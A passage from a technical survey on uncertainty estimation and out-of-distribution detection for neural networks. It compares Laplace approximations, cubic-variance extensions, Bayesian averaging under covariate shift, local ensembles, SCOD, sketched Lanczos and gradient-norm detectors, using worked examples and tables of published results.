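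Real networks don't separate so cleanly, and a large prior variance makes them underconfident on familiar inputs too. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* describes two common ways to choose this variance: checking predictions on held-out data, or maximising an approximation to the probability of the training labels under the whole model. Kristiadi and colleagues object that held-out data lie close to the training data, so they are little help in judging predictions on distant inputs. They instead chose the variance that made the network give high probability to the right labels on held-out images and spread probability evenly across the labels on images of uniform noise.

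That choice affects how to interpret the results, because the distant test images were also uniform noise, scaled up. It also lowered confidence on familiar images. In a two-class version of the experiment, using a pair of CIFAR-10 classes, the last-layer correction lowered confidence from 98.9% to 50.6% on scaled noise and from 96.3% to 76.4% on the familiar test images.

### Making the variance grow faster

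B's averaged probability settles at 0.690, above the even split of 0.5. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace this to how fast the logit's mean and variance grow. In the outermost linear region, the mean grows in proportion to the scale $\alpha$ of the input and the variance grows as $\alpha^2$, so the standard deviation also grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The ratio of mean to standard deviation stops changing, so the confidence does too.

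If the variance grew as $\alpha^3$, the corrected logit would shrink like $\alpha/\sqrt{\alpha^3} = 1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ and the confidence would fall to one half. Kristiadi and colleagues get this growth by adding to each logit a random function with mean zero, built from infinitely many ReLUs. Imagine ReLUs spaced evenly along a line, each switching on at its own point $c$ and each with an independent random weight. At position $r$, a ReLU that switched on at $c$ contributes variance proportional to $(r-c)^2$. Summing over all the ReLUs between 0 and $r$ gives

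$$\int_0^r (r-c)^2\,dc = \frac{r^3}{3}.$$

A finite set of ReLUs would run out at some distance, and from there on the variance would grow only quadratically. The added function has almost no variance near the origin, where the (centred) training data lie, so it needs no further training and hardly affects familiar inputs. Adding a variance of $0.01r^3$ in the example, where $r$ is the distance from the origin, has these effects:

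| Input | Averaged probability | With the cubic term |
|---|---|---|
| A, at (4, 0) | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| B, at (0, 4) | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| A moved to (1000, 0) | 0.9999999 | 0.623 |
| B moved to (0, 1000) | 0.690 | 0.605 |

The confidence changes most for the distant A. The cubic term depends only on distance, so it lowers the confidence even in directions where the data tightly constrain the weights. Kristiadi and colleagues prove, under the linear and probit approximations, that with $C$ classes the confidence approaches exactly $1/C$ as the distance goes to infinity.

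Distance in pixel space poorly distinguishes ordinary unfamiliar images from familiar ones, because both are about equally far from the origin. The method therefore also adds the same kind of random function at each hidden layer, measuring distance between internal representations. The table below shows how FPR95 fell, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images (lower is better). The deep ensemble in the last column averages its members' probabilities.

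| Training images | Single network | Last-layer Gaussian | With cubic terms | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2% | 24.8% | 3.6% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 29.8% | 24.2% | 51.0% |
| House numbers | 17.8% | 15.7% | 9.6% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 69.5% | 63.0% | 74.7% |

These results come from tuning the size of the cubic terms on artificial noise images, which made calibration on familiar images slightly worse. Tuning on natural images closer to the training data improved detection further but worsened calibration more. One multiplier per layer can't give high variance to outliers and low variance to the familiar images right next to them.

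### Scores that stop changing with distance

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, are more pessimistic about this family of methods. They consider a set of ReLU classifiers, which could be an ensemble or several random draws of the weights, and let one feature of the input grow without limit. They prove that four common uncertainty scores all approach fixed values:

- one minus the largest softmax probability;
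- the variance of the class probabilities across the networks;
- the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is highest for an even split;
- the mutual information, which is that entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks, and so measures how much they disagree.

The proof starts like that of Hein and colleagues, with each network ending up in one outermost linear region. Ulmer and Cinà assume that every logit changes at a constant, non-zero rate there. If one class has the steepest slope, the softmax saturates and its derivatives shrink exponentially. Their product with the constant logit rates therefore goes to zero, and the network's probabilities level off. The average over finitely many networks levels off too, and so do all four scores, because they are functions of these probabilities.

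Far from the training data, the scores therefore depend only on how many networks predict each class. Suppose seven out of ten networks assign probability 1 to "cat" and the other three assign probability 1 to "dog". The averaged probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and their entropy is 0.61. The mutual information is also 0.61, since each network's prediction has zero entropy. If all ten networks agree, every uncertainty score is zero and stays zero as the input moves farther away.

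On a small synthetic dataset with two features, Ulmer and Cinà found wide, open-ended regions of constant uncertainty for a single network, for dropout and for an ordinary ensemble. The regions were less clear for an ensemble whose training encourages diverse members. The theorem does not cover categorical features, and they leave open whether it extends to GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.

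This is compatible with the limit below 1. B's averaged probability goes from 0.686 to 0.689 to 0.690, so it levels off well below 1. The disagreement is about what a score should do. Kristiadi and colleagues wanted predictions on distant inputs to stop being nearly certain, while Ulmer and Cinà expect a reliable detector's uncertainty to keep rising as an input moves away. A score that levels off can still be useful, since a threshold of 0.8 separates A at (4, 0) from B at every distance. But a familiar input can also have a probability of 0.69 because annotators disagree about such inputs, and the threshold would flag it too.

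The logit variance does not level off, because it never passes through the softmax:

| Position of B | SD of logit | SD of probability | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 8 | 0.41 | 0.686 |
| (0, 12) | 24 | 0.45 | 0.689 |
| (0, 1000) | 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.690 |

The variance of the logits measures something different from the probabilities. A at (1000, 0) has a logit standard deviation of 100, yet practically all the plausible weights agree on its class. To judge whether the class might change, one has to divide the mean logit by its standard deviation, which gives 10 for A and 0.5 for B at any distance. The variance alone is better suited to flagging unfamiliar inputs.

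It is unclear how much this advantage helps on real images. *Logit Disagreement* reports that its scores detected unfamiliar images markedly better than mutual information on a range of tests, and equally well on the rest. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, they did only as well as the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which also levels off. Probably few of the test images were far enough from the training data for the levelling-off to matter.

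### Averages without sampling

With more than two classes, the usual way to average the softmax is to draw many sets of logits from the Gaussian, apply the softmax to each and take the mean. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, by Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, avoids the sampling by replacing the softmax. The network applies a sigmoid to each logit and divides the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Each sigmoid can then have its own probit correction:

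$$p_c \approx \frac{\sigma\!\left(m_c/\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}v_c}\right)}{\sum_{k}\sigma\!\left(m_k/\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}v_k}\right)}.$$

This replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of the averages. The replacement is exact if the sum of the sigmoids is the same for all plausible weights, and Mucsányi and colleagues prove that its error shrinks with the variance of the sum. The probit approximation adds another error, but the bound on that error does not grow with the number of classes. They also tried $\Phi$ in place of the sigmoid, which makes each average exact.

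The network has to be trained with the new output function. Swapping it in without further training would change the cat, dog and fox probabilities from 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% to 41.7%, 34.6% and 23.7%, even with zero logit variance. For ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues started from a network pretrained with a softmax and trained it for another 50 passes through the data.

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On ImageNet with a last-layer Laplace approximation, the sigmoid formula had an error of 0.0101, against 0.0153 for averaging 1,000 samples from the same model. Since 100 samples also gave 0.0153, sampling noise doesn't explain the difference. The formula is meant to approximate that average, so its better calibration looks like a lucky effect of the approximation error. With $\Phi$ instead of the sigmoid, the two errors were nearly equal,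 at 0.0114 and 0.0118.

Neither approach detected OOD inputs well. On ImageNet photographs with the mildest level of blur, noise and other corruption, the best score for the sigmoid model had an AUROC of 63.9%, and the best score computed from samples had 63.2%. Lightly corrupted photographs still show familiar objects, so this is a hard test and perhaps not a very important one. The formula saves a modest amount of time for large networks, where drawing 1,000 samples made a prediction take about 7% longer, and more for small ones. It also uses only the variance of each logit and ignores correlations between classes.

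### When averaging lowers accuracy

So far the averaging has mainly affected the confidence, but averaging the full network over a more faithful set of plausible weights can also make the predictions themselves worse. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) sampled weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the posterior much more closely than a Gaussian around one peak but took hours on eight graphics processors even for small networks. They compared the resulting averages with ordinary trained networks and with ensembles of ten.

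The averaged networks were more accurate on familiar test images but often much less accurate on altered ones. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a larger averaged network got 44% right, compared with 69% for the ordinary network, although the averaged one led by more than 5 points on clean images. The gap was nearly 20 points for small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers. On digits with added fog or changed brightness, one version of the averaged network did no better than guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

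Izmailov and colleagues explain this with the corner pixel that is black in every training image. The training data don't constrain the weights attached to it, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and each posterior sample contains random values for them. In ordinary training, weight decay shrinks these weights to zero. A bright corner in a test image therefore affects the predictions of the averaged network but not those of the ordinarily trained one.

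The random values average out in a linear model, but not after a ReLU. If the input to a ReLU is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$, the average output is about $0.4s$, whereas a zero input gives an output of zero. This spurious signal grows with the brightness of the corner and passes on to the next layer.

The same thing happens in any direction in which the training inputs don't vary, for example when several pixels add up to the same value in every training image. To test this, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The averaged network lost accuracy, while the ordinary network's accuracy barely changed. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust.

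The objection applies much less to the probit correction. It treats the network as linear in its weights, so the mean logit is the trained network's logit, and with two classes the correction can't change the predicted class. The unconstrained weights affect only the variance, where their effect is a useful warning. Sampling from the same Gaussian and running the full nonlinear network on each sample loses this protection. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* warns that weakly constrained directions can then shift the average prediction.

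Izmailov and colleagues propose a different prior for the first layer, in which the covariance of the weights is proportional to that of the training inputs, plus a small constant. This keeps weights close to zero in directions where the training inputs don't vary. The prior improved accuracy under most of the shifts they tried and made the averaged networks competitive with ensembles, especially on noisy images. It helped little for one network architecture on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast the averaged network was still less accurate than the ordinary one.

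The remedy also makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. B's averaged probability falls to 0.686 only because the second weight's variance is large. A prior that shrinks this variance to 0.01 would give B the same logit variance as A and raise B's probability back to 0.980. The network would then handle a bright corner better if the corner is irrelevant, but if the corner matters, the high probability would make it harder to tell that the input is unfamiliar.

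### Ensembles with and without Gaussians

An ensemble avoids the accuracy problem because each member comes from ordinary training with weight decay. But weight decay can also shrink the corner weights to zero in every member, in which case the members will agree about B and the ensemble will miss the uncertainty that the Laplace approximation catches. Separately trained networks usually end up at different peaks of the posterior, so an ensemble does capture variation that a Gaussian around one peak leaves out.

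Combining the two by fitting a Gaussian around each ensemble member seems natural. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on two image tasks, a text task and the prediction of molecular properties. For each setting they trained 30 networks and combined them into ensembles of up to 20. They compared plain ensembles with ensembles that applied a last-layer Laplace approximation, a more flexible version of it, or SWAG to each member. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through during extra training.

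For a single network, the Gaussians almost always improved the log probability of the right answers on familiar test data, but with ten networks, plain ensembles generally did better than ensembles with Gaussians. To see whether the Gaussians were too wide, Jordahn and colleagues multiplied the covariances by factors between 0.001 and 1 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Narrower Gaussians did better in every case but one, possibly because each network had been tuned to be well calibrated on its own, and averaging calibrated networks can make the ensemble underconfident.

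Large ensembles with Gaussians kept a very small advantage in detecting unfamiliar inputs, but their predictions on familiar ones were worse. Jordahn and colleagues recommend a larger plain ensemble to anyone who has the memory for it. For those who have memory for only one or a few networks, they suggest considering the last-layer Laplace approximation, which needs little extra storage.

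## Comparing a new input with what the training data fixed

A logit gradient matters to the extent that it lies along weight directions the training data left free. A long gradient is not alarming by itself, because the data may rule out the weight changes that would move the logit. If input A moves out to (1000, 0), its gradient grows to a length of 1,000, but all of it lies along the first weight, which the data fix tightly. B's gradient at (0, 4) has a length of only 4, but it lies along the second weight, which the data barely constrain.

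These directions are usually combinations of weights. Suppose two features were equal in every training example. The data then fix the sum of their weights but not the difference, since raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves every training prediction unchanged. The prediction for a new input with features (1, 1) depends only on the sum, so the data determine it. The prediction for (1, −1) depends only on the difference, so it is arbitrary, even if 1 and −1 are both common values for each feature and the gradient is as long as it is for (1, 1).

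### The local-ensembles score

*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) turns this idea into a score for a network that is already trained. The method starts from the Hessian of the training loss, whose eigenvectors $\xi_1, \xi_2, \dots$ are perpendicular directions in weight space. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the curvature of the loss along $\xi_j$. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance $t$ along $\xi_j$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_j t^2$. When $\lambda_j$ is close to zero, the weights can move a long way along $\xi_j$ with almost no effect on the loss.

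Sort the eigenvectors from steepest to flattest, and count the top $m$ as fixed by the data and the rest as free. A local ensemble is the set of networks that result from nudging the trained weights in the free directions only. Let the nudge $\Delta$ be random, with mean zero and variance $\epsilon$ in each free direction, and let the columns of $U$ be the free eigenvectors, so that $\Delta$ has covariance $\epsilon\, U U^{\top}$. A prediction with gradient $g$ changes by about $g^{\top}\Delta$, and the variance of this change is

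$$\operatorname{Var}(g^{\top}\Delta) = \epsilon\, g^{\top} U U^{\top} g = \epsilon\, \|U^{\top} g\|^2.$$

The standard deviation across the local ensemble is therefore $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ times $\|U^{\top} g\|$, the length of the free part of the gradient. This length is the score. It ranks inputs in the same order as the standard deviation, since $\epsilon$ is the same for every input, and computing it doesn't require building the ensemble.

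A large network has far too many free directions to list, but the steep ones are enough:

$$\|U^{\top} g\|^2 = \|g\|^2 - \sum_{j \le m} (\xi_j^{\top} g)^2.$$

Madras and colleagues find the top $m$ eigenvectors with the Lanczos algorithm, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian without forming the whole matrix. They do this once. For each new input, they then compute one gradient and take its dot product with each of the $m$ eigenvectors.

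In the example with $m = 1$, A scores 0 at any distance, while B scores 4 at (0, 4) and 12 if moved to (0, 12). These scores use the gradient of the logit. Using the gradient of the probability would bring back the factor $p(1-p)$ and give B about 0.07 at (0, 4) and 0.00007 at (0, 12).

The logit variance from the Laplace approximation is also a sum of squared gradient components, as Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) point out in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*. It weights each component by $1/(\lambda_j + \alpha)$, where $\alpha$ comes from the prior, whereas the local-ensembles score uses a weight of 0 or 1. Madras and colleagues prefer the 0-or-1 cut-off because dividing by a curvature near zero makes the variance extremely large. Adding $\alpha$ prevents this, but the variance in the free directions then depends almost entirely on the prior.

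The cut-off depends on a setting, $m$, that is awkward to choose. If $m$ is too small, directions that the data constrain count as free and inflate the score, and if it is too large, the score leaves out directions that are free. Madras and colleagues give no rule for choosing $m$, and memory often limited how large they could make it. Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021), in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, used the smallest $m$ at which the scores of all their test points began to settle, which was 12 for a network with at most a few thousand weights.

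### Agreement with real ensembles

If the derivation holds in practice, the score should be high where separately trained networks disagree. Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks on each of four tabular datasets, changing only the random seed. For each test input, they compared the standard deviation of the 20 networks' predictions with their average score. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for Boston house prices, 0.76 for abalone and 0.50 for diabetes, where the networks' predictions varied about ten times as much as on the other datasets. Averaging the scores over 20 networks probably made these correlations higher than they would be with a single network, which is all a user would normally have.

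Madras and colleagues also fitted tiny networks to noisy points on the curve $y = \sin 4x$, with training inputs between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2, and tested them on inputs from −3 to 4. The networks disagreed most beyond the two ends of the training data. They agreed more closely in the gap between 0 and 1, so Madras and colleagues expect extrapolation to be harder to detect there. The networks can agree in the gap and still be wrong, because no training point shows that the true curve rises to 1 there and comes back down. Over the whole range, removing only two eigenvectors was enough for one network's score to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC above 90%. Removing ten worked best, and removing more began to discard free directions.

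Another test resembles the example of the two equal features. Madras and colleagues added features to the tabular data, each a fixed mixture of two existing ones, then broke this relationship in some test inputs by drawing the added features separately. Each value was still ordinary, but the combination was new. The local-ensembles score detected these inputs better than three measures of distance to the nearest familiar example did, and moderate noise in the added features did little to worsen detection.

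Dawid and colleagues tested a network that classified phases of a chain of quantum particles, and scrambled the components of some test inputs. All the scrambled inputs had raised scores, but the network's loss, computed as if its own answer were correct, failed to pick out some of them. That loss is minus the logarithm of the top probability, so this is a small example of the score detecting unfamiliar inputs that the network's confidence misses. Scrambling is a fairly crude way to make inputs unfamiliar, though.

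### SCOD and the Fisher matrix

*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) proposes a related method, SCOD. It replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix and measures the change in the whole predicted distribution instead of a single output.

To get the Fisher matrix for one input, draw a label at random from the network's own predicted probabilities and take the gradient of that label's log probability with respect to the weights. Multiply this gradient by its own transpose, which gives a matrix with one row and one column per weight. The Fisher matrix $F$ is the average of that matrix over the possible labels. It can also be written as

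$$F = J^{\top} F_z J,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits and $F_z$ is the Fisher matrix with respect to the logits. For a softmax classifier, $F_z$ is exactly $\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$, the matrix of softmax derivatives.

The Fisher matrix is useful here because of its link to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the weights change by a small $\delta w$, the divergence between the old and new predictions is roughly proportional to $\delta w^{\top} F\, \delta w$. Averaging over plausible weights with covariance $\Sigma$ gives

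$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta w^{\top} F\, \delta w\right] = \operatorname{Tr}\left(F\, \mathbb{E}[\delta w\, \delta w^{\top}]\right) = \operatorname{Tr}(F\Sigma),$$

and this is SCOD's score. For $\Sigma$, Sharma and colleagues use the Laplace covariance with the training set's Fisher matrix standing in for the Hessian. A new input therefore scores high if its prediction is sensitive in directions where the training predictions were not.

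Neither matrix fits in memory for a large network. However, the Fisher matrix of one input has rank no greater than the number of outputs, and the eigenvalues of the training set's matrix fall off so quickly that the top $k$ eigenvectors carry most of the information. SCOD estimates these eigenvectors from a sketch, a much smaller matrix obtained by multiplying the large one by random matrices.

The offline step takes one pass over the training data. For each example, SCOD runs the network forward, runs one backward pass per output, adds the example's contribution to the sketch and then discards that contribution. This works because the sketch of a sum is the sum of the sketches. At the end, SCOD extracts the eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$ from the sketch.

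Online, a new input also takes one forward pass and one backward pass per output. These give a thin matrix $L$ with $F = LL^{\top}$, and the score is proportional to

$$\|L\|^2 - \sum_{j \le k} \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + c}\, \|L^{\top} u_j\|^2,$$

where the constant $c$ shrinks as the training set or the prior variance grows. This is the local-ensembles subtraction with a gradual cut-off. A direction with $\lambda_j$ far above $c$ drops out almost completely, and one with $\lambda_j$ far below $c$ stays in. Leaving out eigenvectors beyond the top $k$ can only raise the score, so the approximation errs on the side of caution, but it can raise the scores of familiar inputs too.

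The user has to choose the rank $k$ and the sketch size $T$. Offline memory grows in proportion to $T$ times the number of weights. In an experiment on rotated digits, a higher rank improved detection with diminishing returns, and the sketch size hardly mattered as long as $k$ stayed below $(T-4)/6$. Sharma and colleagues therefore suggest making $T$ as large as memory allows and setting $k$ to at least $(T-4)/6$. Memory may still limit $T$ to a fairly small value. For a network with 11 million weights, they used $T = 46$ and $k = 7$. When they restricted the analysis to the last layers, they could use $T = 124$ and $k = 20$.

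### Six test domains

Sharma and colleagues tested SCOD on three regression and three classification tasks, and the table gives the AUROC values. For the classifiers, "plain output" is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The regression networks output a number without an uncertainty estimate, so their baseline is 50% by construction.

| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Plain output | Local ensembles | Deep ensemble | SCOD, all layers | SCOD, last layers |
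|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wines | White wines | 50.0% | 93.3% | 87.0% | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| Rotated images of the digit 2 | New angles, other digits | 50.0% | 67.7% | 78.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Runway on a clear morning | Clouds, later hours | 50.0% | 84.2% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Digits 0 and 1 | Other digits, clothing | 97.2% | 97.4% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Digits 0 to 4 | Digits 5 to 9, clothing | 95.8% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
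| Five CIFAR-10 classes | Small ImageNet photographs | 92.2% | 91.9% | not tested | 90.8% | 93.2% |

The runway images come from a flight simulator. A network uses the view from a camera on a taxiing aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. SCOD took less than 30 minutes to process 30,000 training images. Each prediction then took 18 milliseconds, compared with 2 for the network alone and 31 for an ensemble of five networks.

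For this task, Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the score was high when the network was wrong, which is closer to what a user wants to know. They used clear-weather images from the whole day, so many inputs resembled the training images. They counted an input as unfamiliar if the network's error exceeded a threshold. SCOD separated large errors from small ones almost perfectly.

SCOD's advantage over the network's plain output is large for regression, where a single network otherwise gives no warning. For classification, the advantage is at most 1.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, SCOD did worse than plain entropy when it used all layers, and better only when restricted to the last 15% of the layers. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the early layers detect features common to most photographs, so their curvature adds little information. The sketch is also less accurate when it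 covers more weights.

The best number of layers to include depends on the unfamiliar images. An intermediate number worked best for house numbers and the small ImageNet photographs. For the five CIFAR-10 classes left out of the sketch, the final layer alone worked best, perhaps because the network itself had trained on all ten classes. A user who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect can't tune the number of layers in advance. Without the early layers, SCOD can also miss a problem like the bright corner pixel, as the last-layer Gaussian can.

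### Why the farthest input can score low

With two classes and one logit, $F_z$ is just $p(1-p)$. If $g$ is the gradient of the logit, then $F = p(1-p)\, g g^{\top}$ and

$$\operatorname{Tr}(F\Sigma) = p(1-p)\; g^{\top}\Sigma\, g.$$

The Fisher-based score is the logit variance multiplied by the saturation factor. Applying this formula to the two-weight example gives the first three numerical columns below, up to a constant factor. Sharma and colleagues do not report these results.

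| Input | Logit variance | $p(1-p)$ | Fisher-based score | Exact average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (4, 0) | 0.16 | 0.0177 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| B, at (0, 4) | 64 | 0.0177 | 1.13 | 1.6 |
| B moved to (0, 12) | 576 | 0.000006 | 0.004 | 4.8 |

The score separates A from B very well at (0, 4), but like the first-order spread of the probability, it shrinks far from the origin. Along B's direction it peaks at about 2.4 units from the origin and drops below A's score slightly beyond (0, 12). A detector could therefore flag B but accept an input farther out in the same direction.

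The last column shows that the underlying idea is sound. It gives the exact divergence between the trained network's prediction and that of each plausible set of weights, averaged over those sets, and this average keeps rising with distance from the training data. Its quadratic approximation, which is half the Fisher-based score, fails far from the data for the same reason as the tangent to the sigmoid did.

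Sharma and colleagues write that SCOD does not directly use the network's own output uncertainty. For classifiers, that uncertainty enters indirectly through the factor $p(1-p)$, which may partly explain why SCOD and plain entropy score so similarly on the three classification tasks. The training set's Fisher matrix contains the same factor, so training examples that the network classifies with near certainty add almost nothing to the matrix. A direction can therefore count as free even when many examples depend on it.

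None of this affects regression with a fixed noise level, where $F_z$ is constant. For a classifier, one can avoid the problem by using the logit variance directly.

### Scaling to larger networks

Local ensembles and SCOD both store $k$ vectors, each with one entry per weight. For a network with 200 million weights, a hundred eigenvectors would take 20 billion numbers. Miani and colleagues reduce this storage by sketching the eigenvectors themselves. The Lanczos algorithm produces its vectors one at a time, but rounding errors gradually stop them from being perpendicular, and the usual fix requires keeping all of them. Miani and colleagues prove that one can compress each vector as it appears, discard the original, and make the compressed vectors perpendicular at the end, with a controlled error. The length of the compressed vectors grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights.

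Each method in the comparison had the same amount of memory, enough for three copies of the network's weights. This limited uncompressed local ensembles to about three eigenvectors and a deep ensemble to three members.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Sketched Lanczos | Local ensembles | SCOD | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Clothing | 26% | 27% | 27% | 94% |
| Clothing | MNIST digits | 94% | 80% | 84% | 92% |
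| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 76% | 67% | 68% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 54% | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| Celebrity faces | Food | 95% | 93% | 94% | 88% |
| ImageNet | Eight held-out classes (average) | 62% | 58% | not feasible | not feasible |

The compressed method usually beats the other local methods at this budget, and it runs on the ImageNet network, which has 200 million weights. But its detection there is weak, ranging from 37% for odometers to 83% for volcanoes. It is barely better than guessing on CIFAR-100, where Padhy and colleagues got 73.3% from softmax confidence alone, though with a different network. On the small digit network, all three local scores in the table are much worse than guessing, while the ensemble reaches 94%. So the training data did not fix the predictions for the unfamiliar inputs, but the local scores tended to rate them as more firmly fixed than the predictions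 for familiar ones.

The compressed eigenvectors give a variance but no way to sample networks from the free directions. Miani's doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), adds a method for doing so. It gives the plausible weights a variance of one in every direction that leaves the training predictions unchanged and zero in all others. To draw a sample, the method starts with a random nudge to the weights and splits the training set into batches. It removes the part of the nudge that would change the predictions on one batch, does the same for each of the other batches, and then repeats the cycle. Each removal can partly undo an earlier one, but the cycles converge to a nudge that affects none of the training predictions, at least in the linearised network. For a network with many more weights than training outputs, this takes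 about as much computation as training for the same number of passes through the data.

Averaging over these networks had almost no effect on familiar inputs. On CIFAR-10, average confidence stayed at 95.2% and accuracy at 89.4%, so the original network's overconfidence remained. This is expected because networks constrained to keep every training prediction will rarely differ on a similar test image. A looser rule, also tested in the thesis, preserves only the loss on each training example. It lowered average confidence to 70.1%, well below the accuracy of 85.5%.

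All these methods need the training data, which someone who has only downloaded a trained network does not have. *TULiP* (2025) proposes a score that also linearises the network and perturbs its weights but does not need the original training set. The score was designed for image classifiers and tested on the OpenOOD benchmark.

### Errors that all plausible weights share

A low score means that networks that fit the training data about equally well agree on the prediction, but they can all be wrong. Suppose the first feature in the example predicted the class reliably during training, but the relationship has since reversed. Every plausible setting of the weights then misclassifies A, and A's local-ensembles score is still 0.

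Madras and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this. They trained a network to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, using only men with glasses and women without. The network was wrong on 98% of photographs that broke this pattern, so it had evidently learned to classify by glasses. They repeated the experiment with hats in place of glasses, and with attractiveness as the label, and tested whether they could use the score to pick out the photographs that broke the pattern.

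| Label and misleading cue | Softmax confidence | Local ensembles, prediction gradient | Local ensembles, loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, glasses | 73.8% | 36.4% | 77.0% |
| Male, hat | 67.7% | 54.4% | 68.4% |
| Attractive, glasses | 46.1% | 51.9% | 45.4% |
| Attractive, hat | 43.3% | 58.2% | 45.6% |

Neither version of the score beat guessing on all four. The loss-gradient version computes a score for each possible label, since the true one is unknown, and takes the smallest. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, this amounts to multiplying the free part of the logit gradient by one minus the top probability, so the results closely follow those of softmax confidence and this version saturates too.

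Small changes to the parameters of a network that detects glasses mostly produce other networks that detect glasses. Madras and colleagues accept that their method can't fully replace an ensemble of separately trained networks. Miani and colleagues' result for MNIST digits and clothing supports this, since the ensemble detected what every local score in that table missed.

Separately trained networks won't necessarily disagree on unfamiliar inputs either. The members of an ensemble normally share their training data, architecture and training procedure, so they tend to learn the same shortcuts. If glasses are easier to recognise than faces, every network may learn to rely on glasses, whatever its random starting point. In the sine-curve test, 20 separately trained networks made fairly similar predictions in a gap where they had no data. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the ensemble of three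 did slightly worse than guessing, while the compressed local score reached 76%.

Adding labelled photographs of women with glasses and men without glasses to the training set would remove the problem. Averaging over the exact posterior would leave it in place, because when the prior favours the shortcut, most of the plausible weights implement it.

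## Interpreting gradient norms and curvature on unfamiliar inputs

Local ensembles and SCOD need the training data and enough memory to store many directions in weight space. Measuring only the gradient's length is much simpler, but researchers disagree about whether unfamiliar inputs should make the gradient longer or shorter.

Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, expected gradients to be larger on unfamiliar inputs. A trained network already has features that describe familiar images, so fitting a new label to one should take only small changes to the weights, while an unfamiliar image would also require new features. They trained a network on MNIST digits, and its gradients were much larger on photographs and house numbers. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, expected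 larger gradients on familiar inputs. Their detector, GradNorm, classifies an input as familiar when its gradient is large, and it also worked well in their tests.

### How the label affects the gradient

A new input comes without a true label, so both methods use an artificial one. Huang and colleagues use a uniform label, which gives every class the same probability, and differentiate the KL divergence between that label and the softmax output. Lee and AlRegib apply a separate sigmoid to each logit and use an all-ones label, which marks every class as present. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes both methods as using the uniform label. If both did use it, the two expectations would conflict.

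The last layer is enough to show the difference. Let $h_i$ be the features that enter this layer, and let $W_{ij}$ be the weight from feature $i$ to class $j$. The derivative of a loss with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $h_i$ times the loss's derivative with respect to the logit $z_j$. The table compares two inputs whose features have the same total size but whose logits differ. It gives the sum of the absolute derivatives over three logits, omitting constant factors.

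| Quantity differentiated | Logits 6, 0, 0 | Logits 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, uniform label | 1.32 | 0.49 |
| Cross-entropy, predicted class as label | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Sigmoid loss, all-ones label | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Largest logit, before the softmax | 1 | 1 |

If familiar inputs tend to resemble the first column and unfamiliar inputs the second, familiar inputs have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones under the uniform label, but smaller gradients in the next two rows. Huang and colleagues saw this reversal when they replaced the uniform label with the predicted class. The scores of familiar and unfamiliar images also overlapped much more, and FPR95 rose by 48 percentage points on one set of scene photographs.

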